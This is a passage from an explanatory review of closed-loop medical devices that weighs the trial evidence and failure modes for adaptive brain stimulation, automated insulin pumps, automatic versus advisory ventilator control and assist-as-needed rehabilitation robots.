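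*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the trial's results. Participants kept diaries of their "on-time", the hours when their symptoms were well controlled, and the main measure was on-time without troublesome dyskinesia. The trial would succeed if at least half the participants did about as well on this measure with adaptive stimulation as they had with constant stimulation. In the event, 91 per cent did so with the two-threshold rule and 79 per cent did so with the single threshold.

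Those percentages depend on a lenient cut-off that the researchers added after the fact. A participant could lose almost two hours of good time a day and still count as a success. The result supports only the conclusion that adaptive stimulation is not much worse for most of the people who can tolerate it.

Adaptive stimulation may be better than constant stimulation. Marks and colleagues report an average gain of 1.3 hours of on-time a day with the two-threshold rule, and Medtronic reports 0.6 hours with the single threshold. The trial report treats the two-threshold gain as exploratory, though. Participants didn't know which rule was running, but they did know when they had moved from constant to adaptive stimulation, so their hopes for the new treatment could have affected their diary entries.

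Fifteen people left during enrolment, 11 of them because they failed screening, and 45 reached the evaluation. Only 30 took part in the randomised comparison of both rules. The title of a conference abstract, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, goes on to say that 98 per cent of participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Under the trial's design, however, they chose after the evaluation, so the figure excludes people who had dropped out earlier.

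Small early studies had suggested that adaptive stimulation would save a lot of energy and so extend battery life. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled estimate of about 55 per cent from 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients. In ADAPT-PD, the single-threshold rule saved 15 per cent. The trial report gives a p-value of 0.01 for that saving, uncorrected for multiple tests, but Marks and colleagues call it not statistically significant. The limits on the current probably explain part of the difference in savings between the early studies and ADAPT-PD. Some early studies let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes came back. ADAPT-PD set a minimum current that still controlled symptoms, which protected patients but left less energy to save.

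In clinical use after the trial, the eight patients whom Busch and colleagues treated with the commercial version needed an average of nearly eight programming visits each. Their average rating of overall well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7, but they knew which treatment they were on. Six chose to keep adaptive stimulation. One stopped before programming was finished because the visits were too much trouble for the expected benefit, and another went back to constant stimulation because of persistent walking problems. Clinicians didn't have to approve each change of current, but they had to work out thresholds, limits and delays that constant stimulation doesn't need.

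### Spinal cord stimulation adjusted by the nerve response

Beta activity is an imperfect sign of the disease. The closed-loop spinal cord stimulators introduced earlier instead measure whether the treatment reached its target. They hold at a set point the evoked compound action potential, which is the combined response of nerve fibres in the back of the cord.

A cough can briefly push the stimulation above a level that the patient would tolerate for long, but the patient may feel no discomfort if the device corrects it quickly enough. If the rule reacts too strongly, however, each correction overshoots the set point and the stimulation swings back and forth. When the clinician sets up the device, a screen shows the nerve response, the set point and the current in real time. The clinician can ask the patient to change posture and watch whether the response returns promptly to the set point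 or swings around it.

Treatment can vary even when the device holds the recorded response constant. When the spinal cord moves, its distance from both the recording and the stimulating electrodes changes, so the same recorded response can come from a different number of active fibres. This may be why some patients still feel the tingling vary as they move.

The nerve response does not measure pain either. Some patients get good relief from stimulation too weak to produce a recordable response. Researchers running a trial therefore have to ask patients about their pain, however well the device holds its set point. The main trial, Evoke, compared stimulation with feedback to conventional stimulation and was the basis of the clinical evidence that the manufacturer, Saluda, submitted for FDA approval. Marks and colleagues cite Evoke as validation of the nerve response as a control signal but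 do not report how much pain relief its patients had. Two of them are employees and shareholders of Saluda, so their tutorial is a better guide to how these devices work than to how much they help.

### Automated insulin delivery

Over a million people use automated insulin delivery, which Marks and colleagues call the most mature and widely used form of closed-loop treatment. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, software calculates an insulin dose aimed at a target glucose level, and a pump delivers it.

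Automatic adjustment is harder in an insulin pump than in a stimulator. A stimulator can follow a pulse that is too strong with a weaker one, but insulin under the skin keeps working for hours and the pump can't take it back, so the software has to act on predicted glucose levels. MD+DI's *Tandem's Recalled Insulin Pump App Connected to 224 Injuries* quotes the FDA's description of one such product, Tandem's Control-IQ, which adjusts insulin based on current and predicted readings and can give extra when needed.

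Control-IQ works from a profile that the clinician and patient have programmed, containing the basal rate, carbohydrate ratio and correction factor described in the previous section. If the basal rate is 1.0 unit per hour and glucose is falling towards a low, the software reduces or stops the background insulin, then restores it as glucose recovers. If that happens every night, the programmed rate is probably too high. The glucose readings alone would suggest good control, but the delivery record would show the pump cutting insulin at 2 a.m. each time. Clinicians still have to tune the profile for such pumps, but the need to do so is less obvious.

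The iLet removes most of those settings. It starts from the patient's body weight and then calculates its own doses. Patients announce a meal by its rough size instead of counting grams of carbohydrate. This design suits people who can't count carbohydrate reliably and clinics without the staff to adjust profiles. But the clinician has few numbers to correct if the doses seem wrong, and there is no clinician-written profile to return to if the automation has to be switched off. The patient then needs another plan, such as injections at doses agreed beforehand.

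*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, compares the device with standard care over 13 weeks. Its pooled figure for harm is hard to use because the reviewers recorded whether each participant had any adverse event, whatever the cause. A person with a skin rash therefore counted the same as one with dangerously low blood sugar. The reviewers acknowledge that this affects how the safety results can be interpreted.

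There is strong evidence that automated insulin delivery in general improves glucose control. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults. Adults with automated delivery spent 22 percentage points more time in the normal glucose range than those without it, or over five more hours a day.

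There is much less evidence on rare harms. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found 19 episodes of severe low glucose among 841 young people. In the trials that allowed a comparison, the risk was 1.7 times as high with automation (confidence interval 0.63 to 4.60), so automation could have reduced the risk or raised it several times over. Seven of the eight cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids when the body has too little insulin, occurred with automated delivery. The estimated rate was 2.24 times that of the comparison groups (confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42).

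Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, but there is an obvious way for it to happen. Pump users have no long-acting insulin in reserve, so if a tube blocks or a pump stops, they can run short within hours, however good the control rule is.

### Faults and safeguards

A control loop can go wrong at any of its parts, and the safeguard that works for one may do nothing for another.

#### Sensor errors

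In *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?*, Sousa and Tinkhauser (2025) describe a 41-year-old man whose adaptive brain stimulator responded to his heartbeat. Surgeons usually place the stimulator on the right side of the chest, away from the heart, but they placed his on the left to protect his forehand because he was a right-handed tennis player. The signal peaked regularly, 89 times a minute, and under the single-threshold rule these peaks repeatedly triggered stimulation.

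They propose a quick check in which the patient raises both arms, which moves the stimulator relative to the heart. If the peaks shrink, they are probably coming from the heart. Long-term recordings may not reveal the problem, because heart rate and beta activity both fall at night and rise during the day. A clinician reviewing a month of data could mistake a daily rhythm that comes mostly from the heart for beta activity.

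Human approval would not necessarily catch a bad sensor, as a recall of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors shows. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, some sensors gave readings below the true level, and by 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The notice describes harm from people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin because the reading looked low. A pump under automatic control would make a similar mistake by cutting insulin. In both cases the remedy is a second, independent measurement. The FDA tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor reading doesn't match their symptoms.

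Missing readings can be as dangerous as wrong ones. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a fault in Tandem's software, which misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the reading at the start or end of the gap was above 255 mg/dl. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The recall covered only 63 pumps but was Class I, the FDA's most serious category. Tandem told users to switch off the automatic function, Control-IQ+, and run the pump on their programmed profile, which did not depend on the faulty calculation.

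#### Drift and poor set points

A threshold can become unsuitable within days of a clinician setting it. In three of the 16 brain hemispheres that Busch and colleagues treated, beta strength drifted over several days, so a fixed pair of thresholds sometimes failed to track it and the clinicians had to reset them.

Other thresholds were wrong from the start. The team had only clinic recordings for one patient and chose thresholds that were too high for home use. The current stayed at its lower limit, and symptoms went untreated. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at its upper or lower limit in six of the 16 hemispheres. In one of these six, the clinicians raised the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500.

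The manufacturer recommends recording for several days at home and setting the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime readings. This is a sensible start, but the percentiles describe how the signal varies, not how the patient feels, and the team treated them as a first approximation. Logging the time spent at each limit is a useful safeguard afterwards. If the current stays at the upper limit all day, the device is in effect delivering constant stimulation, whatever mode the screen shows.

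#### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

Wide limits let a false signal cause more harm, but narrow limits can leave the device unable to help. In Berlin, the patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation ended up with an average range of only 0.58 milliamps. For four of the eight patients, the clinicians first set the lower limit too low because they tested it while medication was controlling the symptoms. When the medication wore off and the thresholds were not yet working properly, the current was too weak. Testing the lower limit without medication would have shown this, and the team recommends it in such cases.

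Even a device that adapts correctly may need its limits changed. One patient's current moved between 2.2 and 2.7 milliamps as intended, but tremor returned whenever the current reached the bottom of the range, especially shortly before the next dose. The clinicians raised the lower limit to 2.4 milliamps.

#### Confusion about the mode

People behave differently when they believe a device is adjusting their treatment. Someone whose glucose is high at bedtime might leave the pump to correct it, which is reasonable if automatic control is on but risky if it has switched off.

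The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall t:slim X2 insulin pumps* (2022) lists "Unexpected Open Loop" among four faults affecting 8,399 pumps. In insulin delivery, "open loop" usually means that the pump delivers its programmed doses without adjusting them automatically. The notice warns that the faults, which also included an inaccurate battery display, could lead to high or low glucose or ketoacidosis, but it does not separate the effects of the open-loop fault from those of the others. The manufacturer, Tandem, corrected the faults with a software update.

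A device should therefore show its mode plainly and alert the user when the mode changes. Marks and colleagues also ask designers of spinal cord stimulators to plan for when electrical noise, such as from an induction cooktop or a shop's theft detector, forces the device back to fixed stimulation. The device needs a rule for which current to use then, perhaps the last one it delivered while the signal was good. It also needs to wait until the signal has been clean for long enough before it resumes automatic control, or it will keep switching modes while the patient stands at the stove.

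#### Faults in delivery

Sometimes a patient receives the wrong dose even though the software calculated the right one. In 2026 Medtronic warned users that its MiniMed pumps deliver too much insulin when the pump is well above the infusion site, where the tube enters the body, and too little when it is below. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026) lists 95,704 units of that model, which doses insulin automatically. The safeguard is an instruction to keep the pump no more than 14 inches above the infusion site. The control software may eventually respond to the resulting change in glucose, but it can't remove insulin already delivered.

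For *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, Ferguson and Lin (2024) searched the FDA's adverse event database for reports on automated insulin systems from 2016 to August 2023. Most reports concerned manufacturing defects in the casing that stopped the pump from delivering treatment.

Software outside the control loop can have the same effect. Version 2.7 of Tandem's phone app could repeatedly crash and restart, and the resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the battery until the pump shut down. MD+DI links the fault to 224 injuries. Tandem's first update did not fix it for everyone, according to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, and the company released another on 20 August 2024. A pump's fallback mode cannot help once the battery is flat, so the patient needs an alarm early enough to recharge it and a supply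 of insulin that doesn't depend on the pump.

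## Mechanical ventilation with advice and with automatic control

Mechanical ventilators push air into the lungs of patients who can't breathe well enough unaided. Researchers have run randomised trials of both advisory software and automatic control for these machines. An intensive care unit has the staff to use either. A nearby nurse can read the software's proposal and apply it within minutes, while someone with an insulin pump may wait three weeks for a clinician to look at the settings.

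### What staff adjust, and why the aims conflict

Most of the adjustments concern four things:

- Oxygen. Ordinary air is 21 per cent oxygen, and a ventilator can deliver anything from that to 100 per cent.
- Pressure between breaths. The ventilator keeps some pressure in the lungs after the patient breathes out, so that the small air spaces don't collapse. Clinicians call this PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure).
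- The size of each breath. Staff set either the volume of air or the pressure that pushes it in. When patients start to breathe for themselves, the ventilator adds a smaller push to each breath, called pressure support.
- The number of breaths per minute.

A hypothetical patient's ventilator delivers 500 millilitres per breath at 16 breaths a minute. About 150 millilitres of each breath stays in the windpipe and larger airways, where the blood can't take up oxygen or release carbon dioxide. The other 350 millilitres reach the parts of the lung where it can, giving a useful flow of 5.6 litres a minute. Large breaths can injure the lungs, so a nurse might reduce each breath to 420 millilitres. If the rate stays at 16 breaths a minute, the useful flow falls to 4.3 litres a minute, carbon dioxide builds up and the blood becomes more acidic. Restoring the flow to 5.6 litres would take about 21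 breaths a minute, which leaves less time to breathe out.

The other settings involve similar compromises. Too little oxygen harms the organs, and too much can damage tissue. A higher PEEP may let staff reduce the oxygen, but it raises the pressure in the lungs. Too much pressure support lets the breathing muscles weaken, and too little exhausts them. The best compromise also changes as the patient gets better or worse.

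### How Beacon arrives at its advice

The Beacon Caresystem, from the Danish company Mermaid Care, advises clinicians on ventilator settings. Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*. Sensors in the breathing tube continuously measure air flow, pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and a clip-on pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen. Nurses type in the results of blood samples.

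The software contains equations for gas exchange in the lungs, lung stiffness, blood acidity and the patient's effort to breathe. It adjusts the numbers in these equations until the results match the patient's current measurements. It can then predict how settings not yet tried on the patient, such as the smaller, faster breaths in the example above, would affect blood acidity and lung pressure.

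The software scores each simulated result by weighing the benefits against the harms, and proposes a change if it would improve the score. A six-sided chart shows the clinician the trade-offs. As with StimFit, the proposal depends on the priorities built into the score. More weight on acidity would favour larger breaths, and more weight on lung pressure would favour smaller ones.

A clinician makes the change by hand, and the software uses the patient's response to refit the equations. If the equations stop matching the measurements, the software prompts staff for a new blood sample or a short test at different oxygen levels instead of proposing a setting. Staff can also set bounds on the advice. Under the protocol for the UK trial described below, nurses were to consult the doctor on duty about any proposal outside those bounds.

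### Two trials of Beacon's advice

Vizcaychipi and colleagues tested whether Beacon could get patients off the ventilator sooner. Five UK intensive care units took part, but two recruited only one patient each before the COVID-19 pandemic ended the trial. All the patients had spent more than 24 hours on a ventilator. Staff connected Beacon to every patient but it displayed advice for only half of them, so both groups had the same sensors.

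The researchers had planned for 274 patients, enough to detect a two-day reduction, but analysed 112. The median time from the start of ventilation until patients could manage without the breathing tube was 10.1 days with advice and 9.5 days with usual care. From the day of randomisation, the medians were 6.3 and 7.0 days. Neither difference was close to statistical significance, and a trial of this size could easily have missed a real difference of a day.

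Low blood oxygen affected 16 of the 54 patients who had advice and 33 of the 58 who did not. This is the trial's most encouraging result, but the researchers compared dozens of outcomes, and some would probably differ by chance. The share of time that the pulse oximeter read below 88 per cent did not differ significantly between the groups.

Staff who received advice changed the oxygen setting a median of 9.6 times a day, compared with 4.5 times in usual care. Both groups changed PEEP about equally often, and the differences for the remaining settings were not significant.

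The nurses followed Beacon's advice on 88 per cent of occasions, meaning that they made the proposed change within two hours. On 9 per cent they changed nothing, and on 3 per cent they moved at least one setting the opposite way. If Beacon proposed a new breath volume and a new rate, and the nurse changed only the volume, the researchers did not count the advice as followed. But their count also included changes that a nurse would have made anyway.

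A second trial, in the UK, France and Austria, randomised 95 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and become stiff. It ran from March 2020 to May 2021, during the pandemic. The main measure was driving pressure, the extra pressure that inflates the lungs with each breath. It was 0.34 centimetres of water lower with advice (confidence interval 2.22 lower to 1.54 higher). The researchers could calculate this for only 67 patients, partly because others spent the whole period on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, a treatment Beacon's equations don't cover.

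There was little room to improve driving pressure, which averaged about 14 in both groups. The researchers noted that values below 15 may carry little extra risk. Patients who were breathing partly for themselves had somewhat better oxygenation with advice. The trial's abstract also reports better removal of carbon dioxide, but that result comes from a subgroup the researchers chose afterwards and was not significant across all patients. Eighteen of the 48 patients with advice died, compared with 12 of the 47 without. The trial was too small to show whether this difference was more than chance, and there was no such difference among patients who never needed the external oxygenation machine.

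Advice again led to more adjustments. Staff changed the inspiratory pressure a median of 2.3 times a day with advice and 0.7 times without, and the breathing rate 2.3 times with advice and 0.9 times without. But they followed the advice less often than in the first trial. They followed a median of 66 per cent of each patient's proposals about oxygen and PEEP, and 44 per cent of those about pressure support. The pandemic probably explains some of the difference. The method of counting might also explain some of it, because these figures are medians across patients while the 88 per cent is a share of all occasions.

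Two researchers who worked on both trials, Stephen Rees and Dan Karbing, had previously owned shares in Mermaid Care.

### A ventilator that makes the changes itself

INTELLiVENT-ASV is a mode on ventilators from the Swiss manufacturer Hamilton Medical. The clinician enters the patient's height and sex, which the ventilator uses to estimate lung size, and selects ARDS, brain injury or chronically high carbon dioxide if applicable. The clinician then chooses target ranges for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. According to Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT ASV*, the clinician then monitors and readjusts the targets instead of frequently changing individual settings.

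*Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2013) describes two automatic controllers. One changes the oxygen and PEEP to keep the pulse oximeter reading in range. The other changes the pressure of each breath and the breathing rate, aiming for a carbon dioxide target in patients who make no effort to breathe and a target breathing rate in those who do. Even in this mode, the clinician sets PEEP by hand for patients with brain injury or chronically high carbon dioxide, and the ventilator adjusts only the oxygen.

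The ventilator measures carbon dioxide in exhaled air, but the patient's health depends on the level in the blood, and damaged lungs can widen the gap between the two. If the target range is 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury, an exhaled reading of 40 calls for no adjustment. But if a blood sample shows 55, the patient is getting too little ventilation, and the clinician would have to lower the exhaled target to about 30 to bring the blood level down to 45. Arnal and colleagues corrected the target in this way whenever the gap exceeded 5 millimetres of mercury in a patient who wasn't breathing independently.

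Staff in one French unit used the mode on 100 patients from enrolment until they left the ventilator or died, 392 days in all. Both controllers ran for 95 per cent of the time. In two patients, staff switched off the ventilation controller for a day because the gap had widened and their blood had become severely acidic. In seven others, they switched off the oxygen controls because the pulse oximeter signal was poor. Five of those seven were in shock, which reduces blood flow to the skin, so the sensor can fail in patients whose condition changes fast.

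The team, which included Hamilton Medical staff, reported no safety problems, but they treated each switch-off as a safeguard that worked. Their conclusion also depends on staff having noticed the acidity and taken over. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether patients did better or worse than they would have with manual settings.

### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports a much larger test, the ACTiVE trial. Between October 2020 and June 2025, seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of starting ventilation, if staff expected them to need it for at least a day. The researchers randomised 1,514 patients and analysed 1,201, 602 on INTELLiVENT-ASV and 599 on conventional ventilation.

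Most of the missing fifth of patients were excluded for lack of consent. Staff had no time to ask before treatment began, so they asked patients' representatives afterwards and excluded anyone whose representative refused or hadn't agreed within 72 hours. *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's review of the trial, gives similar exclusion rates, 20 per cent with automatic control and 21 per cent without, so the exclusions probably didn't favour either group.

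The comparison group received better care than many hospitals provide. Staff followed a protocol that kept breaths small and limited the pressure, and at least three times a day they checked whether the patient could start breathing with support. Under the trial plan, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022), clinicians in either group could change the settings whenever they were worried about safety. They rarely abandoned the automatic mode, and the typical patient assigned to it spent 96 per cent of ventilated hours in it.

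The main measure was ventilator-free days, the number of days out of the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. A patient who came off on day 10 and stayed off would have 18, and one who died would have none. The median was 16.7 days with automatic control and 16.3 with conventional ventilation. The odds ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.06, so the difference was not significant.

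The researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement of 1.5 days, not to prove that the two methods were equal, but with 1,201 patients, a large benefit is unlikely. Among survivors, ventilation lasted slightly longer with automatic control, at 3.3 days compared with 2.6, though the confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to 1.4 days. Deaths within 28 days were almost the same, at 37.2 and 36.5 per cent.

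Automatic control kept patients closer to the recommended ranges for breathing and oxygen, but The Bottom Line notes that this result comes from the 13 per cent of patients who had enough data. Severe episodes of low oxygen and high carbon dioxide were also less common, and fewer patients needed rescue treatment such as being turned face down to improve their oxygen (14.4 per cent compared with 20.3). None of these safety differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

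Better settings may have had little chance to shorten ventilation in this trial. Only about a third of the patients were on a ventilator because their lungs were failing. Many of the others were ventilated after a cardiac arrest or for a neurological problem, and needed the machine until they woke up. Clinicians also decided when to remove the breathing tube in both groups, so a patient whose support was reduced sooner by the controller could still have to wait for a clinician's decision.

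Some smaller trials had produced encouraging results. Vizcaychipi and colleagues list several trials of SmartCare, an automatic system that reduces pressure support as patients recover. Two trials, with 144 and 92 patients, found that it shortened weaning, the process of getting a patient off the ventilator. Two others, with 102 and 300 patients, found no overall reduction in ventilation time. INTELLiVENT-ASV's predecessor shortened ventilation in a trial of 229 patients. In a 1999 trial of 200 patients with ARDS, computerised rules that advised clinicians improved a score of how ill patients were, but did not shorten ventilation.

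### Fewer manual changes, more alarms

Automatic control would be useful if it saved staff time, even if it didn't shorten ventilation. An earlier randomised trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV followed 80 patients for 48 hours and measured workload by the number of manual adjustments. Staff made fewer manual adjustments with the automatic mode, although the total, including the ventilator's own adjustments, was higher. Blood oxygen and breath size were in their best ranges more often, but maximum pressure was in its best range less often.

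In *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, Botta, van Meenen and colleagues (2024) compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with conventional ventilation in 53 patients, who each had about three hours of each in random order. They counted alarms as well as manual adjustments. On average, 46 per cent of a patient's breaths were in the best oxygen range with either method. The figures below are averages per patient for oxygen and PEEP.

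| | Automatic | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Manual changes | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Changes by the ventilator | 33.9 | None |
| Alarms | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Total alarm time (minutes) | 6.6 | 2.2 |

The automatic mode saved less than one manual change per patient and added more than five alarms. Some of these alarms don't exist in conventional modes, such as the one that sounds when the oxygen controller switches itself off. Botta and colleagues concluded that fewer manual changes may not mean less work. They didn't time how long staff spent on manual changes or alarms, and an alarm may take anywhere from a glance to ten minutes to resolve. Three hours with mostly stable patients is also weak evidence about the workload on a night shift with a patient who is getting worse.

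Marcus Schultz, who worked on both this study and the ACTiVE protocol, was a part-time employee of Hamilton Medical from January 2022 to January 2023.

The ventilator made 34 changes in about three hours, or about one every five minutes. Approving each one would occupy a nurse for much of the shift, and approving them in batches would slow treatment. Beacon avoids this problem by proposing fewer changes, but staff must make each one by hand, and in both trials they adjusted some settings more often than staff without advice. An advisory system can therefore improve treatment and still add to the workload.

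### Why these results can't show what approval does

Comparing the Beacon trials with ACTiVE does not show the effect of requiring approval, because the trials also differed in almost everything else.

| | Beacon, UK trial | Beacon, ARDS trial | ACTiVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | On a ventilator for over 24 hours | ARDS, on a ventilator for up to 7 days | In their first hour on a ventilator |
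| Number analysed | 112 | 67 for the main measure | 1,201 |
| Comparison group | Usual care | Usual care | Care under a protocol |
| Main measure | Time to coming off the ventilator | Driving pressure | Ventilator-free days |
| Use of the system | 88% of advice followed | 44 to 66% followed, depending on the setting | 96% of hours in automatic mode |

If Beacon had shortened ventilation and INTELLiVENT-ASV had not, the difference might have come from clinicians' review of Beacon's proposals, or from its equations, the choice of patients or a weaker comparison group. The effect of approval is also unclear when no trial finds a benefit, because approval could have prevented some harm in the Beacon trials and caused as much through delay.

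The trials haven't shown that either advice or automatic control gets a broad group of patients off the ventilator sooner than good manual care. ACTiVE gives reasonable evidence that a ventilator can adjust itself for days without increasing deaths, at least in units whose staff know the mode and can step in. It doesn't show that the same would hold in a hospital with fewer nurses, where automatic control might help most.

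### A trial that would isolate approval

To measure the effect of approval, researchers would need to give two groups of patients the same software and randomise only whether its proposals need approval. In one group, a proposal would appear on a screen and take effect when a nurse accepted it. In the other, the ventilator would apply it at once and the nurse could reverse it. Both groups would need the same sensors, targets, limits, alarms and rules for when the software stops. A third group with conventional ventilation would show whether the software itself was beneficial.

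If the automatic group received a change every five minutes and the advisory group a proposal every half hour, the trial would test the effect of more frequent changes as well as the effect of approval. The software could instead calculate a change every half hour in both groups. A second automatic group, with changes made at full speed, would then show how much patients gain from faster adjustment.

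The UK Beacon trial gives a rough idea of how automatic control would differ from advice. Staff followed 88 per cent of the advice, and automatic control would have made the same changes up to two hours earlier. It would also have made the advised changes on the 9 per cent of occasions when staff did nothing. Vizcaychipi and colleagues think automation might help there, because a busy nurse may not have noticed the advice. On the other 3 per cent, staff moved a setting the opposite way, whereas automatic control would have followed the advice. If staff were right, requiring their approval protected the patient in those cases.

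With so few proposals involved, the effect on ventilator-free days would probably be small. ACTiVE needed about 1,200 patients to look for a difference of 1.5 days. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, so a trial looking for a difference of 0.75 days would need about 4,800. A more practical main measure would be the time patients spend outside safe ranges for oxygen, carbon dioxide and pressure. The trial should also record deaths and serious complications, and measure how long staff spend on proposals and alarms, since saving staff time is one of the main reasons to automate.

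Randomising individual patients could weaken the comparison, because a nurse who has watched the software adjust one patient's ventilator may adjust the next patient's in the same way. For decision support, Vizcaychipi and colleagues suggest a stepped-wedge design, in which whole units switch from one arrangement to the other at randomly chosen times. Staff can then learn the system without applying what they learn to patients in the comparison group.

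Staff would still know which arrangement they were using, but independent clinicians could review a sample of the software's proposals without knowing whether a nurse had approved them or the ventilator had applied them automatically. The reviewers should see only what was known when the software made each proposal, since knowing about a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

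## Therapists and algorithms setting rehabilitation devices

A walking robot has to help a patient learn to walk without it, whereas a ventilator does its job by keeping the patient's oxygen in range. Learning a movement takes effort and repetition, and a robot can do so much of the work that the patient stops practising. Keeping the patient's legs on a perfect path for a week may therefore achieve very little. No sensor measures learning directly, so therapists and algorithms rely on indirect signs, such as how far the leg strays from its path or how fast the heart is beating.

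### Helping only as much as necessary

Early rehabilitation robots used strong motors to move the patient's limb along a fixed path. Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Neurorehabilitation robotics*, explain that patients often got used to this help and made less effort. They could also learn to rely on it. If a robot pulls the leg up at every step, for example, the patient may lift the foot less once the robot is gone.

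With too little help, the patient may stumble, strain a joint or tire within minutes, and a patient who fails at every attempt gets little useful practice.

Engineers developed assist-as-needed control to avoid both extremes. The robot gives only the help the patient needs to complete the movement, and less as the patient does more. Many of these robots behave like a spring between the limb and a target path, pushing back harder the further the limb strays. The therapist or the algorithm adjusts the stiffness of the spring.

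One arm robot described later in this section has a nominal stiffness of 10 newtons per centimetre at its highest setting and 1 newton per centimetre at its lowest. If the patient's hand is 3 centimetres off the path, the robot pushes back with 30 newtons at the highest setting, roughly the weight of a 3-kilogram bag, and with 3 newtons at the lowest. But a patient on the lowest setting who strays much further can receive just as much force. Lowering the stiffness gives the patient more freedom to make errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot helps less.

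### How far therapists agree with each other

Therapists choose different settings for the same patient, as physicians do with insulin pumps, so an algorithm that disagrees with one therapist isn't necessarily wrong. Van Dellen, Aurich-Schuler and Labruyère (2023) measured these differences on the Lokomat in *Within- and between-therapist agreement on personalized parameters for robot-assisted gait therapy*. The Lokomat is a robot that holds the patient in a harness over a treadmill and moves the legs with motors at the hips and knees.

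Fourteen children and teenagers with neurological walking problems took part, along with five therapists from one Swiss rehabilitation hospital. For each patient, two therapists independently chose three settings: the walking speed, the share of body weight the harness carried, and the amount of robotic assistance. One of them chose again three to seven days later. Neither could see any earlier choices.

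Each therapist set the robot for a moderate task, which the patient was meant to be able to sustain for 30 minutes, and a vigorous one, for no more than five. Both were meant to keep a natural walking pattern. The researchers combined the Lokomat's two assistance controls into one scale from 40 (least help) to 200 (most). The table gives the median difference between choices for the moderate task, then for the vigorous one.

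| Setting | Same therapist, days apart | Two therapists, same day | Average change from moderate to vigorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (km/h) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.23 faster |
| Body weight on the harness (percentage points) | 2 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 7 less |
| Robotic assistance (points) | 10 and 20 | 15 and 20 | 43 less |

Van Dellen and colleagues concluded that therapists agree very well on speed and body weight but much less well on assistance. On the vigorous task, a quarter of the pairs differed by at least 35 points of assistance, close to the 43 points that separated a moderate session from a vigorous one. One therapist could therefore set nearly the same assistance for a vigorous session as another would for a moderate one.

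The evidence that therapists agreed well on speed is weaker than it looks, because a difference of 0.2 km/h, though small compared with the Lokomat's full range of speeds, is almost as large as the change therapists made to turn a moderate session into a vigorous one. The contrast between assistance and body-weight support is more convincing. van Dellen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing 50 points of body-weight support changed muscle activity about as much as removing 50 points of one kind of assistance. Therapists' choices varied over a much wider range for assistance than for body-weight support, so their disagreements about assistance probably matter more.

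Assistance is harder to set than treadmill speed because its effect is harder to see. If a therapist raises the speed, the patient has to step faster or stumble. If she reduces assistance by softening the spring, the patient may work harder, drift off the path, or carry on as before. A therapist holding the leg can feel how much she is helping, but the Lokomat's screen showed neither how far the leg had strayed from the path nor how hard the motors were pushing.

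Therapists may also have different goals. One may choose a stiff setting so that the patient builds strength by pushing against the robot, while another may choose a soft one to let the patient try different ways of stepping. Van Dellen and colleagues consider both legitimate. They advise therapists to base the amount of assistance on each patient's goal and to guide the patient with instructions, which the study had restricted to a set of standard sentences. They don't recommend making therapists use the same settings, since a patient may need more help on a bad day.

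All five therapists had the same training and met every few weeks to discuss their work. Therapists from different hospitals would probably agree less.

Some inconsistency in a therapist's help may even benefit patients. Hasson and colleagues point out that a therapist never applies exactly the same force on two steps, which makes it harder for the patient to rely on the help. They suggest this could improve learning, but say that the benefit is unproven and that too much unpredictability could do harm.

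### An algorithm and a therapist on the same robot

Fricke and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic versus manual tuning of robot-assisted gait training*, compared how an algorithm and a therapist tuned the LOPES II, a treadmill robot that guides the pelvis and legs with rods. The robot has 13 settings, each ranging from 0 to 100 per cent assistance. Six settings for each leg control help with parts of walking, such as lifting the foot clear of the ground and keeping the knee stable while standing on that leg. The other setting controls help with shifting weight from side to side.

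The algorithm compares the patient's movement with a reference pattern from healthy older people. Every three steps it averages the error for each part of the walk and applies this rule:

- If the error is above an upper bound, raise the assistance by 10 percentage points.
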